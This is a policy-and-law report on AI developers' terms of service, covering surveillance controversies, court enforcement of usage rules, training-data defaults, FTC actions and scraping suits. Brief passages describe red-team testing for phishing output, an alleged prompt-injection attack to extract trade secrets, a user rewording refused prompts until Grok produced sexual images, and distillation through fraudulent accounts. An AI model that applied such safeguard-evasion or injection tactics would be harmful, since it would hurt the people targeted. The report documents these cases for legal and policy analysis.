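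On August 6 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article and had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not name the unit, and would not tell the Associated Press whether it was Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence.

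This time the data was on Microsoft's own servers in Europe, but the company still did not look at it because, as Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents and messages, which could show that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands, but not what was in the files. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The first review had found nothing partly because nobody had yet told Microsoft where to look.

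The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the investigation for never examining the stored data. The criticism is fair as far as the evidence goes, but a cloud company that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would remove a protection that its other customers rely on. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms before going ahead with the suspension.

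It is less clear whether the surveillance stopped. Microsoft cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The Israeli military also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say how it would keep the work from moving to one of them, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, report that the company promised tighter controls on work with national security agencies. It plans closer reviews before it signs such contracts and further reviews as circumstances change. It has also opened a channel for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously. These measures don't let Microsoft read customers' files, but they should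 make it more likely that someone inside the company raises a warning before a newspaper does.

#### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government under a 2021 deal called Project Nimbus. The Guardian reported on its terms from leaked documents, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' conduct, has published extracts. According to these, the companies may not restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use the cloud, and they cannot suspend or withdraw access even if Israel violates their terms of service. Israeli officials asked for these controls to guard against threats they anticipated.

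A Google spokesperson, however, said in a statement also reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that Google's general terms do not cover the deal. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministries accepted a version of the terms written for this contract. Even so, Google can do much less to enforce its policy if it has agreed not to cut off a customer that breaks it.

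The deal also gives Israel a way to monitor its suppliers. According to The Wire, if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send the Israeli government a payment within 24 hours. The amount identifies the country by its dialling code, so the company would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

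The Microsoft case concerned an alleged breach of known terms, while the Nimbus reports mainly revealed the terms themselves. In both cases the information came from journalists and their sources. Microsoft could respond by disabling services because it had sold them on standard terms that allowed this. If the Nimbus reports are right, Google and Amazon gave up that power in 2021, so they could do little more than complain even if they detected a breach. The buyer's size may explain the difference, but so may timing, since Israel secured these terms before it signed, when it could still have refused the deal.

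### Researchers who break the rules on purpose

Enforcement can also fall on people who are trying to make AI safer. Red-teamers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will write phishing emails has to ask for some, probably in dozens of different phrasings. A classifier can have trouble distinguishing these requests from a criminal's. The researcher may lose the account mid-study, along with access to the company's other products, and may also worry about a lawsuit.

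Klyman cites research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers with acceptable use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, an advance promise not to punish good-faith research. Fear of a ban may deter more work than bans themselves do, since a cautious researcher will choose another topic. This fear may also skew the published evidence towards models whose developers are relaxed about testing, or towards open-weight models, where nobody can close the researcher's account.

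A useful safe harbour would have to cover both lawsuits and account bans. A promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher whose account is closed by an automated system. Developers reasonably worry that scammers could claim to be researchers too. They could ask people to register before testing, but a developer that alone decides who qualifies can turn away its critics. A university or another independent body could vet applicants instead, though this would add some delay.

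Adoption since then looks patchy. One of the 2025 Transparency Index's seven indicators on monitoring after release is whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against outside evaluators who act in good faith. IBM met all seven, including this one. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. The other eight companies met some, but their combined scores do not show whether they met this one. The indicator covers only legal action, so a company could meet it and still ban researchers' accounts.

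Several developers offer narrower kinds of help. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclose programmes that give outside researchers free model credits. OpenAI publishes detailed terms for its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, while Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic had left out key terms of its own bounty. In both kinds of scheme, the developer decides which projects or flaws qualify. A researcher whose work falls outside these schemes is in the same position as any other user who breaks the policy.

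## Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US courts may refuse to enforce much of AI developers' terms. When they wrote, they knew of developers that had suspended accounts, but of none that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach. Companies have since sued, but the legal obstacles remain. A developer must show that the user agreed to the terms, and it probably owns no copyright in the material it wants to control.

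### Did the user agree to anything?

Courts decide whether someone agreed to online terms largely by how the site presented them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished three designs in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Courts enforce a "clickwrap", which makes the user click to accept the terms, but not a "browsewrap", which only posts them somewhere on the site. A "sign-in-wrap", which puts a notice near the sign-up button, falls in between.

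ChatGPT used a sign-in-wrap when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and Meta made people click to accept the licence before they could download Llama from its official page. But other people re-upload open-weight models with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

xAI failed to meet this standard in August 2026, though Henderson and Lemley thought any company could. In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, a Grok user sued the company in California for allegedly disclosing private information to third parties. A week later, xAI asked to move the case to Texas under its terms of service, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. The judge refused because the user had never agreed to those terms. The notice on the sign-up page was below a line for existing users, where a new user would probably stop reading, and its white link barely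 stood out from the surrounding light gray text. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, a post on a technology law blog, Goldman notes that xAI could have avoided the problem by putting the notice above the buttons or asking for a second click.

The social network X had won on a similar point the year before. *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Connecticut case in which the court held a user to X's terms even though he said he had signed up through Google. X's homepage linked to the terms in bright blue.

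The *Skaggs* ruling decided only where the user could sue, but its reasoning applies to the whole contract. Unless the user accepted the terms in some other way, xAI could not sue that user for breaching its acceptable use policy either.

A developer's power to change its terms can also weaken them. Two days before *Skaggs*, another federal appeals court ruled in a case about a rent-payment website whose owner could change the terms without notice. The court held that the owner's promise to arbitrate disputes was "illusory" under Maryland law because the owner could escape it at will. Goldman considers such a clause toxic to an entire contract. AI developers that notify customers of changes are in a safer position.

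### Who owns outputs and weights?

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never agreed to any terms. Developers probably don't have this power over their models' outputs. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and it considers that a person who only types a prompt usually has too little control over the output to qualify. The developer has even less control over any particular output. Most developers also give away whatever rights they might have. OpenAI's 2024 terms assigned to the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output.

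Henderson and Lemley expect that copyright won't protect model weights either. An automated training process adjusts these billions of numbers. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody writes the individual values. The numbers are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect a method of operation.

A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though a machine produces it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates something a programmer wrote, while weights do not. Their answer is a reasonable prediction but not settled law.

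Other routes to copyright look weak too. The software that runs a model is probably protectable, but users can usually run the model with a different program. A developer could instead claim that the weights contain its own copyrighted data. That would be awkward for a company that is telling courts, in suits brought by authors, that its models don't store the works they were trained on.

In 2023, Meta tried to use copyright law by sending takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted its Llama model. It gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

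### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract law, which in the US is state law. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, an effect called preemption. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress left that material free for everyone to use.

Most courts ask whether a claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about whether a broken promise is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that it was, because a contract binds only the people who make it. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the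 court held that its contract claim was really about copying and therefore preempted.

A California judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about scraping public posts. He held that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law because X was using mass terms to create a "private copyright system" over posts it didn't own. He distinguished these terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. A company that negotiates its own agreement with a developer, as Intercom has done, would therefore find it harder to use Alsup's reasoning to escape a restriction.

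Courts are more likely to enforce rules against harmful uses than rules against copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the organisers of a disinformation campaign who wrote their posts with ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception and the resulting harm to its business, regardless of who owned the text. Judges would also have good policy reasons to enforce the rule.

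Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once told users in a much weaker clause that if they infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Henderson and Lemley think copyright law would probably preempt such a claim, since Midjourney would in effect be suing over infringement of other people's works. Midjourney removed the clause after researchers testing its model for copied material complained that it discouraged them.

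### What the developer lost, and who promised

Contract damages compensate for a loss, and the developer's own loss is often small or hard to prove. If a user writes a phishing email with Claude, the recipient may lose thousands of dollars while Anthropic loses almost nothing. In *Bright Data*, X could not show that it was injured by the scraping of posts it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to have the same difficulty with outputs whose ownership they have assigned to users.

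Alsup later let X pursue a revised claim that scraping had caused server failures. But a developer would struggle to make a similar claim against a customer who pays for every query and doesn't overload the system. The liability cap in Anthropic's standard commercial terms would also limit what Anthropic could recover from a business customer.

The developer must also sue someone who agreed to the terms. Suppose a user posts a million of Claude's answers online and another company trains a model on them. That company never agreed to Anthropic's terms, so it has not breached them. Anthropic might have a claim against the user, but developers generally let people share outputs, and an individual could rarely pay for the damage. The same limit protects people who are harmed by a model but never accepted its terms. KQED reports that one of four plaintiffs in a dispute over images altered by Grok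 is not alleged to be an X user, so X's rule that users must sue in Texas should not bind her.

### Companies that went to court

Microsoft had already sued ten unidentified people over the abuse of AI models in December 2024. They belonged to a network that made tools for abusing AI services, sold access to the tools and used them to generate sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the conduct as violating both US law and the company's acceptable use policy.

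The lawsuit relied heavily on statutes. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* lists claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking digital locks. Microsoft also brought trademark, racketeering (including wire fraud) and common-law trespass claims. The acceptable use policy helped describe the misconduct, but these claims did not depend on anyone having accepted the policy.

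That was probably a sensible choice because the defendants allegedly got in with stolen API keys, which identify a customer's software to Microsoft. A thief who uses a customer's key hasn't obviously agreed to the customer's contract. Theft also strengthens the hacking claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not commit hacking merely by breaking the rules on how to use it. The Act therefore probably covers someone who enters with a stolen key but not an ordinary subscriber who tricks a chatbot into producing a forbidden image.

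The claim about digital locks is less certain. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that bypassing a model's safety guardrails does not count as breaking a lock under the Act.

Going to court helped Microsoft even before any judgment. According to CyberScoop, the company says its first filing helped it gather more information about the network, and its amended complaint named four people, in Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. Microsoft could still have trouble collecting money from them.

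In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, sued its rival Pathway for breach of contract, and also brought hacking and trade secret claims. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and "prompt injection", meaning inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions, to extract trade secrets. Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss all the claims, arguing among other things that the hacking statute doesn't apply to public websites.

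OpenEvidence also sued two competitors, Doximity and Veracity. The Pathway case ended after Doximity bought Pathway, which left the main legal questions unanswered, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). OpenEvidence then settled with Veracity, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that one of the three suits remained. Doximity has accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition. A small company may settle to avoid legal costs even if it thinks the terms are unenforceable, so these outcomes are little evidence of whether a court would enforce them.

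The clearest exception to Henderson and Lemley's claim came in July 2026, when xAI sued Terry Harwood, a Grok user in South Carolina, for breach of its terms. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls it one of the first cases of its kind. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording refused prompts until Grok turned ordinary photographs into sexual images. The company is seeking damages and a court order permanently banning Harwood, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Harwood, who also faces criminal charges over the alleged sexual exploitation of minors, had not publicly responded when the suit was reported.

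At least one developer has now asked a court for these remedies. But the case is a poor test of most acceptable use policies, since the alleged conduct is a serious crime with or without a contract. The permanent ban may be worth more to xAI than the damages, because a person can try to get around a company's own ban with another false name but risks punishment for contempt if a court ordered the ban. Harwood might raise the problem from *Skaggs* if the sign-up page was the same, although a Texas court would not have to follow the California ruling.

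xAI has other reasons to sue. The Next Web points out that the company is defending claims in London and Baltimore that it is responsible for what Grok produces, and this lawsuit puts the blame on a user. xAI has also used its terms against a person who says Grok harmed her. In January 2026 the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued the company over sexual images that she says Grok made of her without consent. xAI brought its own case in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms by suing in New York. St. Clair called this "jurisdictional bullying" when she asked the judge to throw it out, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

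### The ban on training a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 had a similar rule, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3.1 and instead required developers of derivative models to begin their models' names with "Llama". The bans are mainly meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Researchers at Stanford used distillation in 2023 to build a small model called Alpaca from Llama's weights and ChatGPT's answers.

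If a start-up accepted OpenAI's terms, collected 100,000 answers and trained a rival chatbot on them, it would plainly break the rule. But OpenAI would have assigned the start-up any rights in those answers, so it would be suing over the reuse of text it doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley consider these facts almost the same as those in the Genius case and expect the Second Circuit to reject the claim. A court that follows *ProCD* would be more likely to allow it.

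Competition law is another obstacle. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it agrees to deal only if the other side promises not to compete. The start-up could also argue that it was reverse engineering the model, which trade secret law permits. But courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid this, and it is unclear whether training on outputs counts as reverse engineering.

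OpenAI would also be in the awkward position of asking a court to stop someone from training on its outputs while claiming that copyright law's fair use exception lets it train on other people's work. OpenAI could reply that the start-up made a promise in return for access, whereas many of the people whose work it used never had a contract with it. That difference is real, but winning could still hurt OpenAI by strengthening the claims of websites whose terms prohibit scraping. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this risk is one reason developers have been slow to sue.

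### Accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025 OpenAI and others accused DeepSeek of training its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, after people noticed that R1's answers resembled those of OpenAI's o1. Melissa Holyoak, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by breaking OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, only about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

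The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts. It identified the companies behind them partly from internet addresses and from data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

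Anthropic responded by building better detection tools, checking some types of accounts more strictly, and sharing technical evidence with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Its announcement does not mention a lawsuit.

Anthropic can ban accounts faster than it can sue, but bans did not end the problem. The developers allegedly reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, faster than any court could have acted.

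A lawsuit would also have been difficult to win. If a reseller opened the accounts, the Chinese developer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms itself. Anthropic would have had to reveal how it traced the traffic, and would have risked a ruling that the ban on training competitors is unenforceable against anyone. A US judgment could also be hard to collect in China. The false identities might support a fraud or hacking claim, which would avoid some of these problems, but the judgment could still be hard to collect.

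A government can act against a company that has not agreed to any terms. Anthropic argued that the distillation campaigns were a reason to keep US export controls on advanced chips, because distillation on this scale requires those chips. It warned that the copied models could lack safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. The controls would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors, so it has a commercial interest in them as well. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft at all if nobody holds copyright in the outputs.

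### Suspension without a lawsuit

An AI developer can close an account without first winning any of these arguments, because it controls the servers. Henderson and Lemley accept that OpenAI can refuse anyone access to ChatGPT, whether or not they have logged in. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, built for a group supporting his campaign. OpenAI cited its usage policies and did not have to prove a loss.

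The terms are more useful to a developer as a defence than as grounds for a claim. A paying customer who loses access might sue a developer such as Anthropic for breach of contract, and Anthropic could rely on its clauses on suspension and liability. Preemption would probably not help the customer much, because Anthropic would be defending its decision to stop providing a service rather than claiming control over text.

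A business cannot always cut off whomever it likes. Courts once ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking a company that scraped its public profiles. Suspension also cannot undo a breach. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but closing the accounts would not have removed the answers MiniMax had already collected.

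## What do terms say about using data for training?

Developers generally reserve the right to train new models on what individuals type into their chatbots, unless the user opts out. They usually don't train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. A developer can change these rules much as it changes its list of forbidden uses, although regulators and courts set some limits. Terms can also restrict developers, and many websites now use theirs to forbid companies to collect their pages for training.

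### Defaults for individuals and businesses

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out each company's rules for using chatbot data for training.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on individuals' chats | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
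| How to refuse | Privacy settings | Data controls, the privacy portal or a temporary chat | Turn off Keep Activity or use a temporary chat |
| How long the company keeps chats | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| Business customers | Exempt from the consumer rule | No training unless the customer opts in | No training on chats in Workspace, its office software |

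Opting out may not cover all of a user's data. At OpenAI it applies only to new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Its coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on "full environments", so a programmer who changes only the ChatGPT setting may not have opted out of everything.

Gemini users who refuse training by turning off Google's Keep Activity setting also lose the saved record of future chats and the use of some connected apps. ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their history, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. Google also has people review some Gemini chats. It can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, because it has already disconnected the reviewed copy from the user's account.

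Most AI providers treat business customers and consumers differently, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). A paying user can still count as a consumer. An engineer who uses Anthropic's coding tool through a paid Claude Max account comes under the consumer rule, while a colleague who does the same work through Claude for Work does not.

The more likely reasons are risk and bargaining power. A hospital has a legal duty to keep its patients' information confidential, and a manufacturer may fear that a model will repeat its trade secrets to a rival. These customers have lawyers who read the contract, and many would not sign without a promise not to train on their data. They may also have made promises to their own customers. Intercom, for example, would find it hard to reassure the shops that use its chatbot if Anthropic could train on shoppers' messages. The US government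 has even more bargaining power, and federal purchasing rules restrict suppliers from training on its data.

By contrast, a developer loses very little money when one individual cancels a subscription. This explains the difference but doesn't justify it, since a person's chats about a divorce may be far more sensitive than most office work.

### Anthropic asks its users for their chats

heise online's *Opt-out required* notes that until 2025, Anthropic differed from its competitors by not training on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic changed this policy on August 28, 2025. New users would choose a setting when they signed up, while existing users would see a pop-up window and could delay the choice until October 8. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

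Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's skills, such as coding, and make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate. It extended retention from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training. The five-year period also applied to any feedback users sent about Claude's answers.

Anthropic described the change as a choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use the data unless the user disabled the setting. Both descriptions are fair. The pop-up made the change hard to miss, but users who accepted without changing the setting had agreed to training.

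The new rules covered only new chats and older ones to which the user added a message. Users can delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, but this does not remove its influence from models Anthropic has already trained.

### Zoom backs down

In 2023, customers forced the video-call company Zoom to back down over using their data to train AI. In March it had rewritten its terms to give itself broad rights over customers' data, including for machine learning. Few people noticed until August, when a blog post about the clause spread widely and customers threatened to leave. Within days Zoom added a promise not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats without their consent. Critics objected that a meeting's host could consent for everyone in it. Zoom then removed the exception for consent and said it would not use such content to train its own or anyone else's AI models.

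Zoom's change to its terms affected companies, schools and clinics, which could move their meetings to a competitor. Anthropic exempted its business customers from the start, so the customers with the most power to object had little reason to.

### What the Federal Trade Commission objects to

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may violate the ban if it starts training AI on consumers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

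The FTC's position is that a company cannot withdraw a privacy promise on its own after collecting data from people who relied on it. Under this view, a photo app that promised not to share users' pictures could not later edit its policy to allow AI training on the pictures it had already collected. Anthropic's 2025 policy change carries less legal risk because the company notified its users and excluded old chats from training unless users resumed them.

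The staff statement is not a binding rule, and VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* described it as late, since Google and others had already changed their policies. The FTC also warned companies that sell access to their models that it could act against them if they broke a promise not to train on customers' data, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. FTC enforcement could therefore protect a business customer in addition to its contract.

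The FTC had already acted against retroactive changes. In 2023 it finalised an order against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company. The FTC accused the company of expanding the list of third parties with which it could share existing customers' data without telling those customers. The order required 1Health.io to pay $75,000 and to get customers' express consent before sharing their health data with third parties.

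In a more recent case, a company allegedly ignored its policy rather than changing it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) accuses the dating site OkCupid of giving nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. Its founders had invested in Clarifai, which neither paid for the photos nor signed any agreement limiting what it could do with them. When users later asked about Clarifai, OkCupid denied releasing their information.

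OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled in March 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal data and will impose compliance duties for ten years, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*. Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing* notes that there was no fine. The settlement is a weak deterrent because it carried no fine and came more than 11 years after the photos were shared.

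The FTC has also withdrawn some of its earlier restrictions on AI companies. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel or modify a 2022 privacy order issued when the company was called Twitter. According to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), X says the order blocks its AI work, even though Grok trains on US users' posts by default. Budington (2026), in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, argues that a new name should not free X from its privacy obligations.

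### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can also stop a developer from carrying out its own terms. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. It also covered businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models, unless they had zero data retention, which left OpenAI nothing to preserve. A promise not to store data can thus protect a customer better than a promise to delete it, since a court may order the company to keep the data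 before the deletion date.

OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn it in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Dataconomy adds that Stein pointed to OpenAI's terms, which let it keep data when the law requires it. A user whose deleted chats stayed on OpenAI's servers would therefore have had trouble claiming a breach of contract.

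The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, including chats that users had deleted, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified.

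The publishers also wanted to read some of the chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. OpenAI says the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, hoping to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI appealed to Stein and complied after his ruling. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, it processed the data to remove or mask personal information and limited what the Times could copy. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and OpenAI's terms gave them no way to keep their chats out of it.

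### Websites that forbid scraping

Developers also train on web pages, which they collect with crawlers, programs that visit and copy pages automatically. A website can forbid this in its terms of service, and Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* observes that many companies have rewritten their terms to do so. A website can also post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. A newspaper might use it to allow Google's search crawler but not OpenAI's. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it.

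Restrictions on crawling, in both robots.txt files and terms of service, spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains whose pages are in common training datasets, including C4, a large public collection of web text. Within a year, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often contradicted each other, so developers who wanted to respect the owner's wishes could not always tell what they were.

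Many crawlers do not follow robots.txt instructions. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, varied the instructions on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. The study covered only one institution's websites, and AI search crawlers may fetch pages to answer questions rather than to train models, but the results suggest that site owners cannot rely on robots.txt.

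Ignoring robots.txt may also have few legal consequences. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had in effect broken a digital lock by ignoring the file. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

Terms of service should in principle be stronger, since a contract creates a duty, but a crawler can collect data without anyone clicking "I agree". Proving a loss is also difficult, as X found when Judge Alsup dismissed its case against Bright Data in May 2024. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* explains that under California law, a breach of contract without damage gives no right to sue.

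Meta also lost a case over scraping that January, according to National Law Review's *X Corp Loses Battle Over Public Data Access*. A judge ruled that Bright Data had not broken Meta's terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram. In March another judge dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used scraped data to criticise the platform.

Skadden's *District court adopts broad view* (2024) points out that X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, and that a site that owned its content might have won. A newspaper usually owns its articles, but it can also sue a developer for copyright infringement, as the New York Times has done, so it has less need to rely on its terms. Contract claims matter most to sites that host other people's writing, and those sites are the most exposed to Alsup's reasoning on preemption.

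Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its discussions to train Claude. It claimed breach of contract, interference with its contracts, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and trespass on its servers, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026, as Crowell's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* reports.

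Thompson's reasoning gives websites a way around the *Bright Data* decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026), she found that Reddit's claims arose from limits on "the method and purpose of access", strain on its servers, privacy promises to its users and alleged misrepresentations by Anthropic. The privacy argument is the most distinctive. If Reddit promises to remove a post when its author deletes it, it can't keep that promise for copies a crawler has already taken. X's complaint, by contrast, was largely about the copying and sale of public posts.

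Reddit still has to win in state court, where Anthropic has raised preemption again. The two companies argued about it for nearly two hours on August 12, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). If Anthropic wins this argument, a company accused of breaking Anthropic's own ban on training competitors could cite the victory in its defence.

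## What do business customers and partners get AI companies to promise?

AI developers promise not to train on their business customers' data. The largest developers also promise to defend a paying customer if a copyright owner sues over a model's output, and to pay any judgment. They promise much less about whether the output is correct. A partner that invests billions of dollars in a developer can ask for far more. For example, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence.

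### Copyright indemnities

A company that publishes AI output can infringe copyright without knowing it. If a model reproduces a paragraph from its training data and a retailer prints it in a catalogue, the paragraph's owner can sue the retailer, which had no way to inspect the training data. An indemnity moves that risk to the supplier. Microsoft promises to defend customers, and to pay if they lose, when they use its Copilot assistants or Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. Google Cloud and Anthropic both cover claims about their use of training data and claims about generated output.

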